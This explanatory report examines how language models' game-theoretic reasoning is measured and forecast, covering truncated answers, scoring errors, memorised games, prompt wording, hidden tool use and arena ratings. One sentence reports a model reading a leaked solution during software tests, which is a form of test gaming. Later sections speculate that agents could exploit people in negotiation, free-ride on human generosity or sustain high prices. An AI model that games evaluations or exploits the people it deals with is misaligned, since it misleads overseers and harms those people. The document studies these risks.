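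The blanks also distorted the other models' scores. Wins over opponents that returned blanks raised their ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points. When only the five models with usable data were included, the gap between the best and worst ratings shrank from 626 points to 136. The paper's main finding was a correlation of −0.95 between skill at bluffing and skill at judging what a partner knows. On valid data, the correlation was −0.36 across four models, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85, which is too wide to establish whether the two skills are related.

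In the auction, bidding half the item's value is the equilibrium strategy, so a model that said nothing looked like a perfect player. In general,

recorded accuracy = v × a + (1 − v) × s

where v is the share of valid answers, a is the accuracy of those answers, and s is the share of substitute moves that happen to be right. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of its valid answers right, but the limit cuts off 35 percent of its answers. It scores 58.5 percent if the substitute is always wrong and 93.5 percent if it is always right.

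The same error can look like overthinking. If low effort loses only 5 percent of answers, the model in this example scores 85.5 percent at low effort and 58.5 percent at high effort, even though its valid answers are equally good at both. Raising the limit removes this loss, but not the losses that researchers have caused by forcing a model to keep thinking.

Warning signs of cut-off answers include long runs of identical moves, many answers that end exactly at the limit, and a valid-response rate that falls as effort rises. Checking for blank answers isn't enough. In the clue game, none of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were blank, but the software overwrote 62.5 percent of its moves because the text stopped too early.

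The software should record an unusable answer as missing. Accuracy among valid answers can still mislead, because the model probably runs out of tokens mostly on hard questions. A tester should therefore also report two more scores, one counting every missing answer as wrong and one counting them all as right. In the example, these scores are 58.5 and 93.5 percent, a range too wide to support any claim about depth.

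### Faulty scoring

The answers may be genuine but scored incorrectly. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, each player draws a private value from 1 to 6, claims that value or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns 1. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged claim was true, the challenger loses 2 points and the other player gains 2.

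The first version of the paper gave 34 percent as the equilibrium bluffing rate for players holding a 1, 2 or 3, but that figure came from payoffs the software didn't use. In the corrected equilibrium, a player with a 1 always bluffs, claiming 5 or 6 with equal probability. A player with a 2 always bluffs, claiming 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. The bluffing rate across the three low values is therefore two-thirds.

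This is easy to check for a claim of 6. All the players with a 6 and half the players with a 1 make that claim, so a third of those claims are bluffs. Challenging earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, and the opponent has no reason to challenge more or less often.

In rounds 9 and 10, models with low values bluffed in about 277 of 538 valid moves, or 51.5 percent. Including 268 substitute moves, none of them bluffs, lowered the rate to 34.4 percent. The first version reported that play had converged to within 4 percent of equilibrium because the error from counting substitute moves cancelled out the error in the target.

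After the correction, bluffing rates ranged from 10.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 73.2 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's average was close to two-thirds, but it bluffed 50 percent of the time with a 1 and 88 percent of the time with a 3. The equilibrium player always bluffs with a 1 and never with a 3, so a score based on the average would have made Haiku look much closer to equilibrium than it was.

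Another scoring error affected the prisoner's dilemma. The first version compared the models with players who know which round is last and therefore defect throughout. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number, so the models had no known last round to work backward from.

With the payoffs in this game (5 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator), cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the partner would answer one defection by defecting forever and the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. In valid answers, the models cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time throughout, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun no longer treat this cooperation as a departure from equilibrium.

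*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) also hides the length of its 30-round games, but tells the model in the prompt to expect a good chance of another round. Giving the exact probability would be even better, because the tester could then calculate whether cooperation is worthwhile.

A tester can catch scoring errors by running simple programs through the scoring software before testing any model. A random player, a player that always defects and an equilibrium player should all get the scores that theory predicts. The tester should also compute the exploitability of the supposed equilibrium. An opponent could have gained about 1.05 extra points per round against the old solution to the bluffing game, so this check would have exposed the mistake.

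### Memorised games

A model can give the right answer to a textbook game by recalling it instead of working it out. The usual sign of this is that performance falls sharply when the payoffs change but the game is no harder, as in the beauty contest with a multiplier of 4/3.

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), using eight model configurations from 2024 and 2025. They replaced the action names in the prisoner's dilemma, its payoffs, or both with those of the stag hunt. Mutual cooperation earns 4 points per round under the original payoffs and 6 under the new ones, while mutual defection earns 2 under both. Under the new payoffs, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

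The table shows the average points per player when two copies of a model played 16 rounds with a plain prompt. If both copies always defect, each scores 32 points in every column.

| Model | Original | New names | New payoffs | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
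| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Maximum for two copies | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |

The table switches the paper's headings for the second and fourth columns, which appear to be swapped in the original. The paper lists averages of 96 for the version with only new names, but two copies can't average more than 64 under that version's payoffs.

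Georgousis and colleagues say that new names alone made Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 much less stable and made several models slower to recognize simple opponents. Those results probably come from the version in which both names and payoffs changed. New names alone had little effect on most models. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost about 9 points.

They also treat the perfect scores under the new payoffs as evidence that models recalculated their incentives. But the four configurations at the top of the table cooperated in every version, so they could have got the same scores by ignoring the payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking is better evidence, because it defected throughout the original game but cooperated much of the time under the new payoffs. DeepSeek-R1 mostly kept defecting after the payoffs changed.

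Playing against a program that alternated between cooperating and defecting is a clearer test of skill. In the original game, always defecting against it earns the maximum of 64 points. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking earned 63.4 and DeepSeek-R1 earned 62.6, while the other six configurations earned 52.0 to 55.8. With new names, these two still did best, and no configuration lost more than 4 points.

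Reasoning may therefore have helped, but the evidence is mixed. Turning on thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4's score against this program from 55.8 to 63.4, but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 54.8 to 52.8. Each figure comes from five games. The paper reports a limit of 50 output tokens for every model, but this limit can't have applied to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, since 99.1 percent of its answers were valid. It is unclear how much thinking the other models could do. The study doesn't compare models of different sizes from the same family, so it can't show whether larger models resist such changes better.

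Georgousis and colleagues also tripled the stakes when rock meets paper in rock-paper-scissors. They expect good players to favour the actions with higher rewards. By the printed payoffs, though, the equilibrium is 20 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 60 percent scissors, so a model that played more paper to win the bigger prize would move away from equilibrium. In games between copies, this shift would show up in the frequency of each action but not in total points, because the game is zero-sum and the two copies' scores average zero however they play.

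Hiding a game's name is a common precaution. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never names the dilemma or mentions prison, and calls the actions blue and yellow. But a model may recognise the payoffs anyway. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 and try to collect three that add up to 15. Summaries of their reasoning show that the models often identified tic-tac-toe from the rules alone.

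Randomly generated payoffs, like those in Nie and colleagues' anonymous tables, are a stronger safeguard against the model recognising the game. A tester can also ask the model afterward whether it recognised the game, but a "no" doesn't prove that it didn't.

### Prompt wording

A gap between two models may depend on how the prompt describes the task. Pechon-Elkins and Chun presented the bluffing game as a story, as a formal mechanism and as a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku's bluffing rate stayed between 58 and 59 percent, while GPT-4o-mini's was 8 percent with the story, 67 percent with the formal description and 65 percent with the list. Haiku therefore bluffed far more often than GPT-4o-mini with the story, but slightly less often with the other two prompts.

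The first version of the paper reported no bluffing under the two new descriptions because the logs for those runs lacked the game history the analysis program needed, and the program turned the missing data into zeros. Even the corrected result doesn't show which change in wording mattered. The story was the only prompt that used the word "bluff", and it was also the only one that didn't display the range of allowed claims in every round.

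The story used to present a social dilemma can matter as much. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points, across three models and four games with unchanged payoffs. This estimate is based on rates reconstructed from published work rather than new runs, and it already includes a 30 percent reduction for caution.

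A prompt can also give away the answer. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its description of the prisoner's dilemma stated the Nash equilibrium. Its later tests use random payoffs and randomly assigned neutral labels for the actions, Circle and Square.

A tester should write at least three versions of the prompt before seeing any results, and run all of them at every model size and thinking setting. If a model leads in only one version, its lead may come from the wording. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tested how four models' prisoner's dilemma results depended on the format of the assigned persona, the instructions and the record of earlier rounds, and a tester could vary these too.

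### Maker, generation and social preferences

Comparing model sizes within one family avoids mistaking differences between companies' models for an effect of size. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with more than 30,000 decisions. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played in clearly different ways, even though they all saw the full history, the payoffs and the probability that the game would end.

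Comparing two generations of a model from one company can also mislead. In the bluffing game by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, K2 Thinking returned so many blank answers that it hardly played. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, returned none in a later run, so the two models' results looked very different.

Social preferences learned in training can hide how deeply a model reasons. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* lists an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people. A newer model may seem to reason more deeply than an older one only because its training made it less generous.

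Preferences are a likely cause if the model states the selfish best reply in its reasoning and then picks something else, or if it plays differently when the beneficiary is a program instead of a person. The simplest remedy is a zero-sum game, where the players have no joint gain to share. Shadarevian and colleagues generate such games. In other games, researchers should tell the model to maximise its own payoff, and the opponent should be a program whose winnings go to nobody.

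### Hidden use of code or tools

A model that can run code can solve a large payoff table without reasoning through it, and one with web access can look up the solution to a known game. There is little published evidence of this in strategic games, but GPT-5.6 Sol read a leaked solution far more often at higher effort in the software tests by Sun and colleagues. A bigger thinking budget could therefore improve results by increasing tool use rather than reasoning depth.

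If accuracy barely falls as the tables grow, the model may be running code, especially if its answers are exact to many decimal places. The tester should turn off code and web access, save any log of tool calls, and, for comparison, run an open-weight model on a machine that has neither. The tester can also include a control task that is easy with code but very laborious by hand, such as computing a cryptographic hash of a random string. A correct answer would suggest that the model still has access to code.

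### A design that can credit size or thinking

The following design tests the effects of size and thinking together.

1. **One family.** Use five sizes of one recent generation, with the same training method and numerical compression. Choose dense models, so that a larger model also uses more parameters for each token.
2. **Every size at every budget.** Run each size with thinking off and at three thinking budgets, which makes 20 combinations. Record the tokens each model actually uses.
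3. **Anonymous games.** Generate new payoffs in which each depth leads to a different action. Shuffle the labels, and include a few textbook games to measure the effect of familiarity.
4. **Ample token limits.** In a pilot, raise the limit until fewer than 1 percent of answers reach it at the highest budget. Cut-offs can then change a score by at most 1 percentage point.
5. **Published valid-response rates.** Report the rate for every combination, release the raw answers, and never fill in a move.
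6. **A fixed opponent pool.** Have every model face the same programs at known depths. Sohail and colleagues did this for levels 0 to 2, and a test of current models needs deeper levels too. A shared pool prevents one model's blank answers from inflating another's rating.

If scores rise with size when thinking is off and the models write no reasoning in their answers, larger models do more reasoning in a single pass. If scores rise with size only when thinking is on, larger models make better use of written reasoning. If all sizes gain equally from a bigger thinking budget, thinking helps regardless of size.

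Telling these patterns apart takes a lot of data. With 200 separate questions per combination, the margin of error for one score is up to 7 percentage points. Testing whether thinking helps a large model more than a small one requires comparing two gains, which doubles the margin to about 14 points. Bringing it back to 7 takes 800 questions per combination. Giving every model the same questions should reduce the number needed.

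None of the main published studies crosses several sizes with several thinking budgets.

| Study | Sizes within one family | Thinking settings for one model | Unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kader and Lee | None | None | In part |
| Jia and colleagues | Two to four in some families | None, only a change of prompt | Mostly textbook types |
| Teo's Qwen 2.5 study | Six | None | No |
| Nie and colleagues | None within one generation | None | Yes |
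| Zhang and Sarkar | None | None | Yes |
| Shadarevian and colleagues | None | Low and high effort | Yes |
| Georgousis and colleagues | None | On and off, for two models | Familiar games with changes |

Teo's study comes closest to ruling out other causes of a gain from model size, and Shadarevian and colleagues' study comes closest for thinking time. Zhang and Sarkar's games and fixed-level opponents would best suit a test of both factors together, though the scoring would need to be fairer for opponents with noisy moves.

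## Forecasting the strategic ability of future agents

A forecast of "strategic ability" has to specify which ability it covers, because models can improve at one strategic task without improving at another. The table lists five abilities worth forecasting, with a measure for each.

| Ability | Measure | Where the measure runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Depth on demand | Deepest level at which a model finds the exact best reply half the time, when told the opponent's level | The game's deepest distinct level, such as 9 in Ring 11–20 |
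| Accuracy in new games | Largest anonymous payoff table for which it finds a near-equilibrium half the time | No fixed limit, though simple rules also solve some large tables |
| Horizon | Longest unfamiliar game it solves half the time by backward induction | No fixed limit |
| Adaptation | Payoff against real people, as a share of what the best reply earns | 100 percent |
| Winnings in open-ended settings | Rating or profit against a fixed pool of opponents | When the model beats everyone in the pool |

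### Fitting a curve

A percentage score flattens near 100 even if models keep improving, so a forecaster needs a test that can always be made harder. A test can also have a ceiling that isn't obvious. In the betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 0.64 chips per game above the average model in April and May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.72 above it in September. The best scores from Google and Anthropic models stayed at 0.63 and 0.45.

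The apparent lack of progress over the summer may reflect the limits of the test. The strongest models already broke even against equilibrium play in the games that the researchers could solve, and two players near equilibrium can't win much from each other. The September scores are also uncertain by about 0.2 chips either way. Harder games would make differences between models easier to see. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times the gap across all 50, or 1.35 times after adjusting for the size of the stakes.

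The forecaster next has to choose a variable to fit the measure against. Model size is a poor choice for the strongest models, because their makers generally don't publish it. For training compute, outsiders usually have only estimates. Release dates are easy to find, but a trend over time assumes that developers will keep improving models at the same pace. A general capability score avoids that assumption, but the forecaster then has to predict that score too.

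Several curves will usually fit the same points. In an invented example, the longest game that the best model solves half the time grows from 4 decisions to 8, 16 and 31 over four half-yearly tests. One forecaster fits steady doubling, 4 × 2^t, where t is the number of half-years since the first test. Another fits a curve that levels off at 100 decisions, 100 / (1 + 24 × 0.46^t).

| Half-years (t) | Measured | Steady doubling | Levelling off at 100 |
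|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 31 | 32 | 30.0 |
| 4 | ? | 64 | 48 |
| 5 | ? | 128 | 67 |

Both curves come within one decision of every measurement, but a year later one predicts almost twice as much as the other. Steady doubling is plausible, since halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles its horizon. The forecast for t = 5 should therefore be a range at least as wide as 67 to 128.

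The forecaster can estimate how wide the range should be by fitting the curve to only the older models and measuring how far its predictions miss the newest models' results.

### Ratings across model generations

Public game arenas provide the longest real data series. Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched Game Arena in August 2025 with eight models playing chess, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek R1. Chessdom reported that OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition. The standard of play was unimpressive, and the verdict in the launch announcement, quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, was "not very well atm!"

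By November 2026, o3 was 17th in chess among the 39 models that *Schedule, Rank, Profile* rates. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 percent (counting a draw as half a win) and a 400-point lead means 91 percent. The table compares o3 with the best model in six of the ten games.

| Game | Best model | Lead over o3 | Expected score against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
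| Lines of Action | Gemini 4 Carbon | 981 | 99.6% |
| Dots and Boxes | Claude Fable 5.2 | 795 | 99.0% |
| Chess | Gemini 4 Carbon | 717 | 98.4% |
| Dark Hex | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 361 | 88.9% |
| Bargaining | Gemini 4 Carbon | 130 | 67.9% |
| Poker | GPT-6 Astra | 106 | 64.8% |

The leads are largest in board games where both players see everything, and smallest in poker and bargaining, where players must reason about hidden information and each other. Models may still have improved as much at poker, because luck decides more poker matches and so compresses the ratings. Some of the leads are also estimated from results against common opponents, since o3 stopped playing in early October, before Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 joined.

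The ratings also allow a rough test of forecasting. For each company, the next table gives the rating predicted for one model by a straight line fitted to the ratings of the four models before it.

| Models used for the line | Next model | Chess: predicted, actual | Bargaining: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 | Opus 5.5 | 978, 976 | 152, 234 |
| Gemini 3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | 1,404, 1,459 | 211, 208 |
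| GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | 1,341, 1,010 | 292, 206 |
| The same GPT models | GPT-6 Astra | 1,341, 1,437 | 292, 246 |

Claude Opus improved so steadily in chess that the line misses by only 2 points. In bargaining, the same method predicts no improvement on Opus 5 and misses by 82 points, about a quarter of the range across all 39 models. (The test is slightly too easy, because the arena fits all the ratings together, so the newest model's games can affect the older models' ratings.)

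In the GPT rows, it is also unclear which model counts as the next one. GPT-6 Sol is the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol by name, but it cost a third as much per chess move and played worse. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they mean the best available model or the best at a given price.

A change in software can also look like progress. During 2026, the arena retested eight models with a new harness, the program that connects a model to the game, and their overall ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points, equal to the final gap between it and Opus 5. The ratings of models whose setup didn't change also shifted, by −27 to +19 points, as new opponents arrived.

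Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model overall, came last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, although it wrote about 46,000 tokens per turn, more than any other model. A technical fault could explain this as easily as weak play, so a forecaster would want to know its valid-response rate before treating the score as a measure of skill.

There is less evidence on social deduction, in which players try to work out who is lying. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the arena's Werewolf ratings in January. The November ratings don't include Werewolf, so they can't show a trend.

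### Negotiation and general ability

Negotiation tests often separate models poorly. *SocialGym* (2026) ran a tournament of 18 games among ten models. GPT-5-mini did best at negotiation, and the other nine finished within 27 Elo points of one another. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came second in the two economic games. Gemma3-4B came second in simple matrix-style games, while the larger Gemma3-12B came last.

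This could mean that negotiating skill grows slowly with general ability, or that these games are too easy or too noisy to show a difference. Game Arena's leaderboard also scores each negotiation only as a win, a draw or a loss, so a model gets no direct credit for finding a deal that benefits both sides. A company choosing a negotiating agent may care more about such deals than about beating the other side.

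Results from other games predict a model's game results better than its general ability does, though general ability also predicts some of them. Shadarevian and colleagues tested ten models on six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The models ranked in nearly the same order as in the original betting games, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was still 0.90 after the researchers accounted for each model's score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. With only ten models, the interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00.

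They also predicted the models' strengths in ten newly generated games before the models played them, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. This forecast was about how existing models would do in new games, not how good future models will be.

### What could speed progress up

A forecast based on the trend in general-purpose models would miss gains that training on a game can produce. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a language model that learned from the results of chess search over seven rounds of training. Its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, with one dip, and ended more than 450 points above the Gemini model it was compared with.

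Training can improve small models too. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B forfeited 121 of 160 tic-tac-toe games through illegal or unreadable moves before training. After training, it forfeited none of 154 and drew all 16 games against a fast, cheaper frontier model, but it still lost 84 games to stronger models. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to make legal moves. Neither study shows that skill at one game carries over to bargaining with people.

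Better tools can raise playing strength without changing how deeply the model itself reasons. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), coding agents wrote chess engines, the best of which had an estimated strength of about 2,000 to 2,200 Elo. An agent that can write such an engine can use it to look ahead. Forecasts should therefore allow these tools when predicting winnings and exclude them when predicting the model's own reasoning depth.

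Cheaper thinking makes deeper reasoning and repeated attempts affordable. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an analysis that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year.

Prices in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have nearly the same overall rating (284 and 278), but the average cost per turn fell from 24.8 cents to 2.4. Claude Haiku 5.5 roughly matches Claude Opus 4.7 at about one-eightieth of the cost. However, the price of the best play has not fallen, and the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, costs 27.7 cents per turn.

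Most of the gain from extra thinking seems to come at the lower effort settings, so a model that uses 13 times as many tokens may play only slightly better. Cheaper tokens will therefore not raise strategic ability by the same factor.

### What may not improve with scale

A model needs information about its opponent to choose the right depth, and a larger model can't compute information it doesn't have. Shadarevian and colleagues had language models write complete strategies as programs, then tested other models against those programs. They scored each model on five solved games, where 0 is the worst possible response to the program and 1 is the best. When the prompt disclosed the program's strategy, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 (values above 1 reflect sampling error). When the prompt didn't disclose it, the models scored 0.81 and 0.71.

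Those matches lasted only one deal, so future models may do better with a long record of past play. GPT-5 has done so against opponents at levels 0 to 2. But in Alekseenko and colleagues' beauty contests, only one of five models came closer to the winning number than a fixed rule of taking two steps of reasoning.

Cooperation is even harder to extrapolate, because it depends heavily on what developers train a model to value. Affonso describes a decline in cooperation across generations of OpenAI's models, but it is based only on small models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4o Mini. Among Anthropic's models, the small Haiku versions cooperated about 40 percent of the time and the larger ones about 70 percent.

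Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The published rates imply that defection rises from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, which is less than double. That increase is still large enough to ruin a working relationship. A forecast based on either developer's past models could easily get the direction of the next change wrong.

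### Will agents routinely out-reason people?

One view is that agents will soon routinely out-reason people and could exploit them. People usually take one or two steps of reasoning. Models from early 2026 could already take up to ten when told how deeply their opponent reasons, and stronger models now play some unfamiliar betting games at close to equilibrium. Once an agent knows a person's habits, it may find the best reply to them as well as GPT-5.4 did against programs disclosed to it. Falling prices would let anyone use such an agent for everyday transactions.

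The weakest part of this argument is the inference from play against programs to play against people. A disclosed program follows fixed rules, but people are inconsistent and, as Barak and Costa-Gomes found, may play differently when they know they are facing a model. No published experiment appears to have measured how much the strongest models of December 2026 can win from people in unfamiliar games.

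Teo takes a different view in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, an essay from May 2026. It describes choices with two equations:

human choice = classical choice + δ

model's choice = classical choice

The classical choice is the one standard theory recommends, and δ is the systematic gap between that choice and human decisions that results from limited thinking. Teo argues that a model shows almost no gap in textbook games because it reproduces the solution from its training data. In a new game, the model has to compute an answer, and its compute budget, context length and training data limit how deeply it can reason. The resulting gap has a different pattern from the human one.

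The essay makes several predictions that researchers can test:

- In new games, a model's gap should change with its compute budget and jump when it reaches the limit of its context. It should not depend on how the prompt describes the opponent.
- People's gap should stay nearly the same across five or more rewordings of a game, while a model's answers should shift with the wording.
- In a repeated game, a person's last choice should help predict the next one, even after accounting for the state of the game. A model's last choice should not.
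- People should depart further from the classical choice against a named opponent than against an anonymous group, by at least half a standard deviation. Teo expects that models won't share this tendency.

If a model showed the human pattern in a new game, that would count against Teo's account. Teo wants researchers to search major public training datasets for the game before they test the model, so that no one can make excuses for the result afterward.

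The evidence is mixed. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini's play depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, as Teo would predict, but Claude Haiku 4.5's hardly did. The models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested in the beauty contest responded to descriptions of their opponents. This makes indifference to opponents seem less likely, but it isn't a direct contradiction because the beauty contest is a textbook game.

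Teo also lets the classical choice be an equilibrium in one game and a level-k prediction in another. A researcher who picks the definition after seeing the answers could make almost any gap disappear, so the definition needs to be fixed before the test starts.

The two views are partly compatible, because a limit on reasoning depth could still be far above human depth, and cheaper compute and longer contexts would raise it further. They differ most over unfamiliar games. If agents are about to out-reason people in general, each new generation should do better against people even in games unlike anything in its training data. On Teo's account, gains in such games should depend mainly on the compute budget and shrink as the games become less familiar.

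### Negotiation

If agents can out-reason and exploit people, someone who negotiates alone against an agent will tend to get a worse deal, especially if the agent has a record of their past negotiations. It would help to keep that record private and to use an agent of one's own. The modest leads in bargaining ratings suggest that an agent's advantage in negotiation may be smaller than in a board game, though those ratings come from models playing one another, not people.

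If Teo is right, an agent may handle a standard negotiation well but misjudge an unusual one. It may also misjudge people by expecting them to play as game theory prescribes. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In theory, the second player should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30 percent of the sum. An agent that expected people to follow the theory would offer too little and lose deals that a less sophisticated negotiator would have closed.

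### Markets

In a market where agents reason better than people, the agents would at first profit mostly from human traders and weaker agents. As more strong agents entered, those profits would shrink, much as the best models can win little from one another in the betting games.

Deeper reasoning might also make markets more stable. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied agents that learn from observed play, sample a plausible guess about their opponents' strategies, and respond to it. Kang proved that such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, provided their initial beliefs don't rule out what the others do. The proof excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. In five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a marketing game, copies of Qwen 3.5-27B behaved as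 the theory predicts.

A stable market can still be bad for customers. Firms that compete repeatedly can reach an equilibrium in which each keeps its price high because the others would punish a cut. According to Kang, only agents that plan beyond the next move can sustain this equilibrium. More foresight could therefore lead to higher prices.

Teo argues that the greater danger comes when conditions change suddenly, because agents with similar training data could then make the same mistake at the same time. The betting games provide a hint of this, since Shadarevian and colleagues found that models of similar ability chose the same action more often than models from the same company did.

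### Mixed groups of people and agents

In a group that shares costs or work, agents that reason deeply about their own payoff could free-ride on human generosity or cooperate only until the last round. Whether they do will depend on their goals as well as how deeply they reason. On Teo's account, naming group members instead of showing only a group total should change people's behaviour more than the agents', so a test with anonymous players could be a poor guide to how a real team behaves.

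How an agent responds to mistakes may matter just as much. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 usually returned cooperation, but it cooperated only 4.5 percent of the time after its partner defected. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after a defection 0.3 percent of the time. Either model would therefore be unlikely to cooperate in the next round with a person who defected once by accident. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever returned cooperation, so being generous to it would rarely benefit its partner.
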